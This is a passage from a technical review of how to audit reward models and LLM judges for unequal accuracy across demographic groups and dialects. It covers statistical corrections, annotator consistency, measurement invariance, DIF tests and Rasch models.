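where $m$ is the number of pairs per person and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's pairs are. Even a tiny $\rho$ of 0.02 gives a design effect of about 1.9. The 45 pairs are then worth only 24 independent ones, and standard errors are 1.4 times as large. This would raise the gap expected by chance from seven points to about ten for religion, and from two to about three for location.

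Li and colleagues describe no correction for repeated testing or for pairs from the same person. Some of their results are strong enough not to need one. For RM-Mistral-7B and location, the probability of such large differences arising by chance was 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰, which would remain very small even if the data contained only a third as much independent information as the test assumed. The religion results are harder to interpret because the significance tests suggest that some religious groups differ, but the smallest groups may account for much of the gap.

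A permutation test would handle most of these problems. The auditor shuffles the group labels among people, keeping each person's pairs together, and recalculates the largest gap. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one, given the actual group sizes and the dependence within each person's data. To allow for many comparisons, the auditor can record the most extreme result across all attributes and models in each shuffle.

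### Different prompts

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so reward models may agree less with a group because it asked about topics on which the models are less accurate. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether groups differed in how often they raised each one. They clustered standard errors by participant and controlled for conversation type (unguided, about the participant's values, or about a controversial subject). Of the differences they tested, 11% were significant at the 1% level. For example, Black participants discussed climate change less than White participants did, and Americans asked about abortion more than participants from any other region.

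Topics also affected which chatbots people liked. The chatbot zephyr-7b did well on controversial questions but not in free conversations, while the opposite was true of claude-2. A group that asks more controversial questions will therefore tend to prefer different chatbots, even if its members would choose the same responses as everyone else to the same questions.

Suppose a reward model agrees with each group on 70% of pairs about practical questions and 58% of pairs about controversial ones. If 40% of one group's pairs and 60% of another's are about controversial questions, the overall agreement rates would be 65.2% and 62.8%, a 2.4-point gap caused entirely by the mix of questions.

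Reweighting removes this gap. The researcher calculates each group's agreement rate separately for each kind of prompt and averages the results with the same weights for every group:

$$\alpha^*(s) = \sum_k w_k\,\alpha_k(s).$$

With equal weights, both groups in the example score 64%. Matching prompts on the same topic across groups has much the same effect. Neither method works if one group has hardly any prompts of some kind, because a handful of pairs then gets a large weight.

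In this example, the mix of questions could explain an eight-point gap only if the groups' shares of controversial questions differed by 67 percentage points. PRISM's groups don't seem that different. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked a large reasoning model, Kimi K2.6, to guess participants' characteristics from their conversations. It beat the strategy of always guessing the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency. Simpler classifiers trained on the internal states of two smaller models did somewhat better than such baselines, but still poorly. Topic differences could well explain a point or two of the regional gaps, but probably not most of them.

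Besides balancing topic, opening and later turns in PRISM need to be treated separately, because the later choices are usually closer. Matching on the size of the reward gap is also reasonable, and the logistic regression in effect does this. But matching on the gap between a user's own ratings is a mistake, because those ratings are the outcome. Groups may also use the slider differently, so pairs matched on a 20-point gap may not be comparable.

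The best solution is to have people from different groups judge the same responses. This happened by accident in a few cases in PRISM, where Kirk and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical prompts from varied participants. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed when the question was the same, so not all the variation in PRISM comes from what people asked.

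Community Alignment, a dataset released with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), makes it much easier to compare groups on the same responses. It has 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses. Neplenbroek and colleagues report that 19,981 of the 26,521 conversations in the English part, which comes from people in the United States and India, began with one of 560 set prompts. When two groups judge the same set of responses, the difficulty of the prompt and the closeness of the responses are the same for both, so neither can cause a gap in agreement. Later turns can still diverge because each person continues the conversation differently. In DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations, people from many groups also judge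 the same items, but they rate safety rather than choose between responses.

### Do the answers reflect real preferences?

In the noise model above, people have settled preferences and sometimes misreport them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no preference to report. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were only weakly related. People give an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, or they make one up on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

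To look for this in PRISM, the researchers collected cases where one person gave ratings at least 15 points apart after nearly identical prompts. They report 136 such cases among 683 candidates (20%). But in 71 of the 136, the responses weren't identical, so it was reasonable to rate them differently. In 44 cases, the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved no real preference and 14 involved a preference made up on the spot.

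These cases don't show how often ratings flip without a count of the exact repeats that got similar ratings. The same greeting may also deserve a lower score when a better one appears next to it.

The other experiment used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. To measure each person's inconsistency, they divided the variance of that person's ratings within a theme by the variance in random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated the prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half.

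Filtering out the inconsistent half of the annotators would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points, because the two halves are equal in size. The paper's summary overstates this effect as 13 points, which is the gap between the halves.

The researchers also simulated small labelling projects by drawing five annotators at a time and taking the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. They report that filtering annotators by consistency flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix gives 17 flipped prompts when they kept only the more consistent annotators, and 11 when they kept only the less consistent ones. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% seems to be the sum of both counts, and removing the inconsistent annotators flipped about 11%. Removing a random half would also flip some close verdicts.

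The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. A theme such as privacy contains both mild and serious requests, so someone who distinguishes carefully between them can have a higher ratio than someone who doesn't. A better test in the same paper compares prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. But there were only three such pairs, and the rate ranged from 5% to 24% across them.

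Race, gender, age, education, income and politics had small effects on the inconsistency ratio, none clearly different from zero. If the same is true of choices between chatbot responses, unequal consistency explains little of the agreement gaps between these demographic groups. The evidence is weak, because the analysis included only 97 annotators and the measure is doubtful, but it is enough that someone who blames a group's low agreement rate on careless answers should have retest data from that group.

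### When a correction hides a real failure

An auditor who overestimates a group's flip rate will make the reward model look better for that group than it is. Suppose agreement is 65% in one group and 70% in another, and both groups flip 10% of the time. True fidelity is then 69% in the first group and 75% in the second. If the auditor wrongly assumes a flip rate of 20% in the first group, the formula gives 75% there too, which hides a real six-point gap. Small retest samples make such errors likely, so the corrected result has to include the uncertainty in the flip rate.

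The formula also assumes that flips are unrelated to the reward model's errors. They may well be related, since close pairs are hard for both annotators and the reward model. A careful auditor would estimate flip rates separately for close and distant pairs.

People within a group can also disagree because their preferences consistently differ, not because their answers are noisy. If 60% of a group always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, a system that knew each person's preference could predict every choice. But two members chosen at random would agree only 52% of the time, so an auditor who treated agreement between people as the ceiling on accuracy would wrongly conclude that no system could do much better than a coin toss. To separate noise from differences of opinion, the auditor needs the same people to judge the same pair more than once.

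Filtering is risky for a similar reason. *Position* found that the less consistent annotators were also more permissive about harm, so dropping them changes the group's average opinion as well as its noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested reward models only on the 291 pairs with strong preferences, out of 673 where people preferred one response. This gives a clearer signal, but if the members of one group tend to express their preferences mildly, the same filter would remove most of their choices. Dropping small groups is a common way to avoid noisy gaps, but as Lum and colleagues point out, nobody then checks how well the model works for them.

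People can also look inconsistent or indifferent because none of the responses is what they want. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses written to express different values. Their choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all the responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and these covered only 41% of the preferences people had shown. In 60–80% of cases, four responses from one model included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security.

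A religious user who asks for comfort after a death may thus have to choose between secular answers. The user then chooses based on length or tone, so a reward model that would score a religious answer far too low can still agree with this user as often as with anyone else. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods couldn't learn preferences about these values from PRISM's responses, so audits based on PRISM may miss such gaps. Asking a single model for four responses that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional option from 15% to 60%.

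Reweighting by topic can also hide a problem. If older people ask more about elections, and the reward model ranks answers about elections badly for everyone, reweighting removes the gap between age groups. This is correct in that the model doesn't predict older people's preferences worse on the same question. But the model is still wrong more often in the conversations older people have, so auditors should report both the raw and reweighted gaps.

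## Do ratings and reward scores mean the same thing in every group?

Repeating questions, balancing topics and recruiting more people remove some artefacts from an agreement rate, but all of these checks depend on the assumption that a given rating expresses the same opinion in every group. Comparing reward scores requires a similar assumption, that a score of 3 means the same quality in every dialect and for every user. This assumption is called measurement invariance. Researchers have a well-developed theory of how to test it and have found clear violations in reward models and LLM judges, but there seems to be no published test of it on people's choices between chatbot responses.

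### The definition and its levels

Psychologists call the thing a question is supposed to measure a latent trait, because nobody can observe it directly. It might be a student's ability in maths or a user's opinion of a response. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, adopts a definition from 1989 under which scores are measurement invariant if

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

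for every score $x$, trait level $w$ and group $v$, where $F$ is the distribution of scores. Once you know someone's true opinion, in other words, knowing their group tells you nothing more about the rating they will give. The groups' average ratings can still differ, as long as their opinions differ.

Since $w$ is hidden, researchers ask several questions about it and fit a factor model, which treats each answer as a straight-line function of the trait:

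$$X_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i.$$

$X_i$ is the rating on question $i$ and $\xi$ is the person's opinion. The intercept $\nu_i$ is the expected rating when $\xi$ is zero, the loading $\lambda_i$ is the number of points the rating rises for each unit of $\xi$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the rating. A researcher fits the model in each group, then requires more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups.

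| Level | What must be equal across groups | What a researcher can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which trait | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Also the variance of $\varepsilon_i$ | How far individual ratings scatter |

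Suppose gardeners' ratings of how helpful a response is follow $60 + 15\xi$ and anglers' follow $52 + 15\xi$, where $\xi$ is the rater's opinion of the response. The loadings are equal (15), but the intercepts differ (60 and 52), so anglers give eight points less for the same opinion. Someone who checked only the loadings would wrongly conclude that anglers like the responses less. *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, a paper on minority groups' IQ scores, describes a belief, then widespread in testing, that equal loadings are enough, and shows that measurement bias can go unnoticed unless the analyst also tests the intercepts.

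The last level, strict invariance, matters when someone applies a cut-off. Suppose two groups have the same opinion of a response and both rate it 70 on average, but the standard deviation of the ratings is 5 in one group and 15 in the other. About 2% of the first group and 25% of the second will rate it above 80. Meredith argues that fairness requires strict invariance, using the example of hiring, where equally qualified people from two groups would otherwise have different chances of getting a job.

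Meredith notes that scores can be invariant between women and men but not between the smaller groups formed by dividing each sex by age. An auditor who finds that ratings mean the same thing to women and men therefore can't assume that they mean the same thing to young women and old men.

### Finding a single question that behaves differently

Factor analysis analyzes all the questions together, while tests for differential item functioning (DIF) check one question at a time. In a DIF test, researchers compare answers from people in two groups who are equal on the trait. Since nobody knows people's true levels of the trait, researchers usually match them by their scores on the other questions.

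In preference data, a pair of responses can play the part of a test question. Imagine 20 pairs, each with one response that is mainly informative and one that is mainly supportive. The trait is a person's taste for supportive responses, and the matching score is how often they chose the supportive response on the other 19 pairs. Here are invented results for one pair, with 100 people in each group:

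| Supportive choices on the other pairs | Gardeners choosing the supportive response | Anglers choosing the supportive response |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Some | 15 of 30 (50%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Many | 35 of 50 (70%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Everyone | 54 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

Within every row, anglers chose the supportive response much more often than gardeners did, so something about this pair appeals to anglers in particular. Perhaps the supportive response mentions a fishing trip. The totals don't show this difference because anglers generally like supportive responses less than gardeners do, which makes the two totals almost the same.

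The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the rows into one odds ratio. In row $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of anglers who chose the supportive and the informative response, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same numbers for gardeners, and $T_k$ the total. Then

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_kD_k/T_k}{\sum_k B_kC_k/T_k} = \frac{4.57+5.25+3.64}{1.71+2.25+1.50} \approx 2.5.$$

Among people with the same general taste, anglers' odds of choosing the supportive response are about 2.5 times gardeners' odds. The odds ratio from the totals alone is only 1.2. If the pair of responses worked the same way for both groups, we would expect 50 anglers to choose the supportive response, given the row totals, but 58 did. The difference is significant at the 5% level (the chi-squared statistic is 5.8, and the threshold is 3.84).

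Logistic regression can make the same comparison without sorting people into rows. The analyst predicts the choice from the matching score, the group, and the product of the two. A group effect alone means that the odds of choosing a given response differ between groups by the same ratio at every level of the trait. An effect of the product means that the difference grows, shrinks or reverses as the trait changes. The equation looks like the slope and intercept test for rewards, but its predictor is the person's own behaviour on other pairs rather than the reward model's score.

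DIF tests can miss a bias that affects every question in the same direction, which is a serious problem for preference data. The matching score comes from the same questions, so the tests detect a question that behaves differently from the rest. If every question is off in the same direction for one group, the matching score is off too, and no question stands out.

### Why an invariant score can still treat groups differently

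A score can mean the same thing in every group (measurement invariance) without predicting equally well in every group. Millsap proved that when groups differ on the trait, an invariant score generally has different regression lines in those groups. Equal regression lines are therefore not evidence of measurement invariance, though psychologists have often treated them as such. Borsboom and colleagues attribute this error to treating the outcome as the trait itself and to assuming that if scores predict outcomes equally well in both groups, outcomes must also predict scores equally well. An audit of a reward model can avoid the conflict between invariance and equal prediction by having both groups judge the same responses.

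In a related result about selection, Borsboom and colleagues proved that an invariant test can still give less accurate decisions for one group than for another once someone sets a pass mark. Several colleagues they asked had thought the decisions must be equally accurate. In an invented example, a developer blocks every chatbot response whose reward is below a cut-off. At each level of quality, the same share of English and Bengali responses passes, so the reward treats the two languages alike. But the Bengali responses are worse on average, so the developer's decisions can still be less accurate for one language than for the other.

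| True quality | Share that passes | English responses | Bengali responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | 5% | 10 | 40 |
| Poor | 30% | 20 | 30 |
| Good | 70% | 30 | 20 |
| Very good | 95% | 40 | 10 |

The filter's sensitivity, the share of good and very good responses that it passes, is 84% in English and 78% in Bengali. Its specificity, the share of poor and very poor responses that it blocks, is 78% in English and 84% in Bengali. Users most notice the share of passed responses that are good, which is 90% in English and 68% in Bengali.

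The languages differ because "good or better" combines two levels, good and very good. In English, most responses in that class are very good and pass easily, while in Bengali most are only good. Borsboom and colleagues show that this happens quite generally when two groups have different averages and equal spread on the trait. Sensitivity is higher in the group with the higher average, and members of that group who pass are more often suitable. The group with the lower average has higher specificity, and its members who fail are more often unsuitable. Heesen and Romeijn later corrected and generalised these results in *Measurement invariance, selection invariance, and fair selection revisited* (2023), and drew attention to their use outside psychological testing.

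Setting a separate cut-off for each language could equalise sensitivity. Borsboom and colleagues point out that people widely regard separate pass marks for job applicants as unfair, and that such pass marks may be illegal. The objection is weaker for chatbot responses, which have no claim to equal treatment. But when a much larger share of the English responses is good, no pair of cut-offs can equalise all the error rates unless the reward model makes no mistakes. An auditor who finds unequal error rates at a common cut-off hasn't yet shown that the score means different things in the two languages.

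### What people mean by "helpful"

Ghafouri and colleagues apply measurement invariance to the people who label preference data. In their example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. If interpretations differ between groups, averaging the groups' labels combines judgments of different qualities.

Suppose people rate two responses on how informative, supportive and helpful they are. Response A scores 90 for information and 40 for support, and everyone agrees on this. Response B scores 40 and 90. Gardeners' helpfulness ratings follow

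$$\text{helpful} = 10 + 0.7\,\text{informative} + 0.1\,\text{supportive},$$

and anglers' have the two weights swapped. Gardeners then rate A at 77 and B at 47 for helpfulness, while anglers give 47 and 77. If both groups did the task again a month later, they would give the same ratings. As Ghafouri and colleagues stress, this is why the retests and rewordings that expose careless or improvised answers can't expose a difference in meaning.

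DIF tests may also miss this difference. If anglers read "helpful" as "supportive" on every pair, all the pairs shift together, which is the blind spot described above. Here, the separate ratings for information and support reveal the difference by showing what each group means by "helpful".

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a developer might personalise the model if groups disagree because they value different things, but should fix the question if they disagree because they read it differently. These causes are harder to separate than this suggests. Anglers may call B more helpful because they would rather receive it, in which case their answers do predict their preferences. A developer could check by asking both "Which response is more helpful?" and "Which would you rather have received?" If anglers choose B for the first question and A for the second, the problem is the word "helpful".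 If they choose B for both, a reward model that ranks A higher mispredicts what anglers want.

Experts can disagree just as consistently. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a 2026 study of chatbot answers about mental health, reports that in 163 of the 170 cases where one expert rated a response's boundaries 4, another rated them 2. It attributes this to fundamentally different standards for good boundary-setting. But one expert could simply be stricter, which is a difference in intercepts and would leave the ranking of the responses unchanged. There is better evidence of a problem with meaning in the correlation of 0.914 between ratings of how severe a harm would be and how likely it was, since the experts seem to have treated the two questions as one. These findings are about individual experts, however, so they don't show whether demographic groups differ.

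Groups may also mean different things by a tie. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) models people's preferences between language models as a baseline plus separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics. To check whether adding these effects is reasonable, it compares how often people in each combination of groups chose a tie, treating ties as a sign of uncertainty. This check works only if every group uses the tie option in the same way. If one group chooses a tie when both answers are fine and another only when they have no idea which is better, equal tie rates would hide a difference in opinion.

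Testing properly whether ratings mean the same thing in every group would take more information than a preference dataset usually contains. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, it requires information about the annotators and several questions about each thing being measured. A single overall choice can't show whether its meaning differs between groups, because there is nothing to compare it with. The groups should also judge the same responses, or differences in content will get mixed up with differences in meaning. Interviews in which annotators explain how they read the criteria would help to interpret the statistical results.

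Existing datasets meet some of these conditions. *PRIMEAPE* has verdicts on both overall quality and narrower criteria, so a researcher could check whether the same criteria drive the overall verdict in each language, though the small samples would make the result imprecise. In Community Alignment, the response sets that many people judged could serve as the items in a DIF test if enough annotators each judged a good number of them.

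Ghafouri and colleagues recommend differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, factor analysis and interviews, but their experiments test only consistency. So we don't know whether "helpful" means different things to different demographic groups of annotators, or how much of the disagreement in preference data this would explain. The closest work uses the right kind of statistical model, but it is about hate speech.

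### The same content in another dialect

A reward model is easier to test than a person because a researcher can hold the content fixed, change only the dialect or the description of the user, and score the text again. If the score changes but the quality hasn't, invariance fails, though it is hard to make sure that the quality hasn't changed.

Mire and colleagues translated 1,843 RewardBench prompts and their responses into African American Language. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated pairs. Their average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, and 12 of the models had statistically significant drops after a correction for multiple tests.

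A constant penalty for the dialect would cancel within each pair, so the translation must have changed some responses' scores more than others.

Some of the errors are serious. When a user asked in mainstream English for their partner's iPhone PIN, one model preferred the response that refused. After translation into African American Language, it preferred the response that gave out a PIN. Another model compared responses to a question about where to euthanise a sick dog, which was worded the same in both versions. It chose a sympathetic answer that suggested seeing a vet when the responses were in mainstream English, but a flat refusal when they were in African American Language.

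The translations may explain part of the drop. They were made using ten rules for grammar and ten for spelling that reflects pronunciation. Three speakers of African American Language had checked the grammar rules, and each rule gave acceptable results at least 91% of the time. In an earlier validation of the spelling rules on social media posts, speakers gave 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The drop might therefore reflect unnatural text more than the dialect itself. The study doesn't include a comparison with mainstream English made equally unnatural, which would help separate the two effects.

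Scores were much less uniform on human-written text. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 texts in African American Language, mostly tweets, alongside versions that people had put into mainstream English. Six of the 17 models gave significantly higher scores to the mainstream versions, nine to the African American Language versions, and two showed no clear difference. All 17 had favoured mainstream English on the rule-based translations. The tweets had no prompts and don't resemble chatbot responses, so the two results don't clearly contradict each other, but the mixed scores make it doubtful that reward models penalise the dialect in general. The tweets also had no preference labels, so they can't be used to confirm or refute the drop in accuracy.

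When prompts in the translated data were in African American Language, every model gave higher scores to a response in mainstream English than to the same response in African American Language, with standardised differences between 0.34 and 0.85. Training on these scores would push a chatbot towards answering in mainstream English.

A reward model that favours mainstream replies may be correctly predicting the preferences of many speakers of African American Language. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which speakers found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. But that preference would not justify less accurate judgements of which response has better content when both are in dialect.

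### The same response to a different user

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) kept the response identical and changed only who was asking or being asked about, whereas a translation changes the response as well as the prompt. The researchers built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was described as black or white, or as female or male. An LLM, following a policy developed with domain experts, then picked out the pairs where the difference shouldn't affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers kept the responses with no gendered or racial wording that would have to change with the prompt, and used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score each one under both versions of the prompt.

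The reward model scored the same response 0.24 points higher, on average, when the prompt described a white person instead of a black person, and also 0.24 points higher when it described a man instead of a woman. The response scored higher with the white person in 69% of comparisons and with the man in 74%.

A shift that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out in training. It would matter mainly to a developer who applied one cut-off to all users or compared average rewards between them.

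The shift was not constant, though. Demir and colleagues split the responses by the prompt they were written for:

| Responses written for | Gain from the white or male version of the prompt |
|---|---|
| White prompt | 0.331 |
| Black prompt | 0.153 |
| Male prompt | 0.379 |
| Female prompt | 0.088 |

The average of the two rows for race, 0.24, is the constant part. Half the difference between them, 0.09, is a bonus that a response gets when the model scores it under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the bonus is 0.15. The bonus doesn't cancel, so it can change which response wins. If two responses, one written for each gender, score equally on average across the two prompts, the one written for a man leads by 0.15 under the male prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives it a 54% chance of being preferred, compared with 46% under the female prompt.

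An effect this small hardly matters for a single pair, but training applies it repeatedly. When Demir and colleagues trained the small model on these rewards in the standard way, it learned to write different responses for different groups, and the reward model preferred each group's responses only under that group's prompt. After training, the model's answers more often differed between groups in substance or tone, or commented on the user's race or gender without being asked.

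The study covers one reward model, one racial contrast and one gender contrast. The researchers acknowledge that people could dispute their decisions about when demographic information is irrelevant. They also didn't ask black or white users, or women or men, which responses they preferred. If women preferred the responses written for the female prompt, the bonus would make the reward model match their preferences better, even though it violates the study's definition of invariance. Such a preference seems unlikely for cooking instructions, but a swap test alone can't rule it out.

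Comparing average scores across different texts gives even weaker evidence. The test results that Song and colleagues report for their abstracts imply that academic discipline accounted for between 3% and 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the reward model, which is too much to be chance. But testing invariance requires comparing texts of equal quality, and Song and colleagues assumed the abstracts were equally good because experts had written them all. Most of the models also ranked the disciplines similarly, which could reflect a shared bias or real differences between the abstracts, such as clearer writing or titles that reveal more of the content.

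The same gap can look small or large depending on the measure. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had one of the smallest gaps when Song and colleagues divided the gap by the model's mean score, and one of the largest when they compared it with the spread of scores within disciplines. The second measure is better because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero point, but neither shows whether the reward model or the abstracts cause the gap.

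### Separating strict raters from bad comments

When many raters answer several questions about many texts, a low rating could come from the text, the question or the rater. The many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates all of them on one scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it to compare LLMs with people as raters of hate speech. For comment $n$, question $i$, rater $j$ and two neighbouring answers $k-1$ and $k$, the model is

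$$\ln\frac{P(\text{answer } k)}{P(\text{answer } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is how hateful the comment is and $\delta_i$ is how hateful a comment has to be before raters endorse the question. The question about genocide has a higher $\delta$ than the one about disrespect. The rater's severity is $\alpha_j$, and a more severe rater demands more before calling a comment hateful. The threshold $\tau_k$ is the extra step from one answer to the next, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree".

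Suppose $\theta = 1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0$. A rater with a severity of 0 has log-odds of 0.5, so they choose the more hateful of the two answers 62% of the time. A rater with a severity of 1 has log-odds of −0.5 and chooses it 38% of the time. The severity term accounts for this gap without changing the comment's score, provided that the more severe rater is equally severe about everything. If a rater is more severe only on some questions, or only about some groups, the equation needs another term, which measures the failure of invariance.

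Sachdeva and Boudol used a corpus in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, from general sentiment to calls for genocide. They added nine LLMs as raters, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, and kept the comment and question values fixed at the estimates from the human ratings. All nine LLMs called comments hateful more readily than the median person did, which the study describes as being less severe.

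They didn't do so evenly. Of 90 combinations of LLM and question, 30 had a significant extra term. The LLMs were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech", but generally less likely than expected to rate a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude from the largest disagreements that LLMs interpret the extreme questions more literally than people do and the general one more broadly. The problem is similar to the one with "helpful", in that the same words on the form measure somewhat different things in people and in LLMs.

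The LLMs agreed well with each other on the question about violence (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the thresholds between their answers were still out of order, so a higher answer didn't reliably mean a more violent comment.

To look for differences by group, the researchers took 5,990 comments whose target most annotators agreed on and added a term to their statistical model for each combination of LLM and target. Of the 126 terms, covering nine LLMs and 14 target groups, 82 were significant. Chance would produce only about 13, even with a lenient 10% threshold. All nine LLMs were more likely than expected to find hate in comments about Muslims, and most were less likely to find it in comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable LLMs tended to be less likely than expected to find hate, while the less capable ones tended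 to be more likely.

"Expected" here means expected from the human ratings. If human annotators underestimated how hateful comments about Muslims were, an LLM that rated them correctly would appear biased. The many significant terms therefore show that LLMs treat targets differently from people, but not which of them is wrong.

More importantly for fidelity, the study varies the group a comment is about, not the group judging it, so we can't tell from it whether an LLM judge reproduces Muslim readers' ratings better or worse than other readers'. Sachdeva and colleagues found in an earlier study (2022) that human annotators rate comments differently when the target is a group they belong to.

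The same model could be applied to preference data by replacing comments with chatbot responses, and hate-speech questions with questions about how informative, supportive and helpful each response is. The raters would come from different groups, and the equation would gain a term $\gamma_{ig}$ for each combination of question $i$ and group $g$. If anglers were harsh on every question, their severity terms would account for it, while $\gamma_{ig}$ would capture unusually high ratings for "helpful" compared with their own ratings on the other questions. But the Rasch model assumes that all the questions measure one trait, and equally strongly. If one group's "helpful" ratings track how informative a response is and another's track how supportive it is, the misfit should show up mainly in the diagnostics. Describing it would take a factor analysis with separate loadings for each group.

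## Do demographic groups account for the differences between users?

Demographic groups mostly don't account for the differences between users, as far as anyone has measured. People in the same group differ from one another far more than the groups' averages do, and someone's past ratings usually predict their next one better than their age, gender or education does. Demographics are therefore a poor way to predict what one person will like. A reward model can still predict one group's preferences worse on average, and only a comparison of groups would show that.

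### A separate line for each person

The most detailed evidence on PRISM comes from *PEBS*, which gives each of 1,394 participants their own regression line. The method starts with one reward model fitted to everyone's choices, then describes person $j$'s rating of response $i$ as

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, r_{ji} + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}.$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ is how many points the person's rating rises for each extra point of reward. Rewards are measured from the person's own average, so the offset $\beta_j$ is the rating they give a response with average reward. This is the slope and intercept comparison from testing, with each person treated as a group of one.

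Participants gave between 6 and 144 ratings each, and the ratings scatter widely around the line, with a standard deviation of 23.5 points. A line fitted to a few such ratings can be badly wrong. The method therefore moves each person's estimates part of the way towards the average for everyone, which statisticians call shrinkage. For the offset, the formula is

$$\hat\beta_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\hat\beta_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\beta_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}.$$

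Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of people's true offsets, and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this person's estimate, which falls as they give more ratings. The slope uses the same formula with its own variances. The method estimates $\tau^2$ by subtracting the variance due to sampling error from the variance of the fitted offsets.

In PRISM, the estimated variance is 115.7 for offsets and 26.2 for slopes. For a hypothetical participant with ten ratings whose rewards have a variance of 1, the sampling variance of both the offset and the slope is 23.5²/10, or about 55.

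| | Average for everyone | This person's own ratings | Weight on own ratings | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 60 | 80 | 0.68 | 73.5 |
| Slope | 10 | 2 | 0.32 | 7.4 |

For a response one point above this person's average reward, the common line predicts a rating of 70, the person's own line 82, and the shrunk line 81. Shrinkage moves the slope further towards the average because true slopes vary less, so an unusual slope estimated from ten ratings is more likely to be due to chance. With 100 ratings, the weights would rise to 0.95 and 0.83.

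### How much the correction gains

On ratings held back from the fitting, the common line had a root-mean-square error of 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.7, and shrinkage reduced it to 23.3, 8.6% below the common line. The reduction was 5.9% in a stricter test that held back whole conversations.

Offsets account for most of the improvement. Correcting them alone reduced the error by 7.5%, correcting slopes alone reduced it by 0.7%, and correcting both reduced it by 8.6%. Correcting offsets helped even with shuffled rewards, which contain no information about the responses. So most of the improvement comes from learning that some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, which has little to do with how well the reward model predicts their preferences.

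*PEBS* then tests whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency predict people's slopes and offsets. After a correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offsets remained significant, and gender explained just 1.8% of the variance in offsets. With equal numbers of women and men, their average offsets would differ by about three points, while individual offsets have a standard deviation of about eleven.

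The six features don't include ethnicity or religion, two of the attributes with the widest agreement gaps in the audit by Li and colleagues. Region is one of the six, and it had no clear link to slope, which is some evidence against the regional gaps in that audit. But the reward model in *PEBS* was trained on PRISM participants' own choices, so it may fit the regions better than the off-the-shelf models Li and colleagues tested.

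### Why the correction can't change agreement

Suppose the participant in the table sees two responses, one with an average reward and one with a reward a point higher. The common line predicts ratings of 60 and 70, and the shrunk line predicts 73.5 and 81. Both lines give the second response the higher rating, because any line with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order. *PEBS* proves this and confirms it in the data, where accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both with and without the correction.

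The offset matters even less for choices, because it cancels when two scores are compared. The slope can change the predicted probability of a choice, and a flatter line moves it closer to 50%. *PEBS* reports that the average Bradley–Terry loss fell by 5.7%, although it barely changed for the typical pair. The paper attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets, which is hard to reconcile with offsets cancelling.

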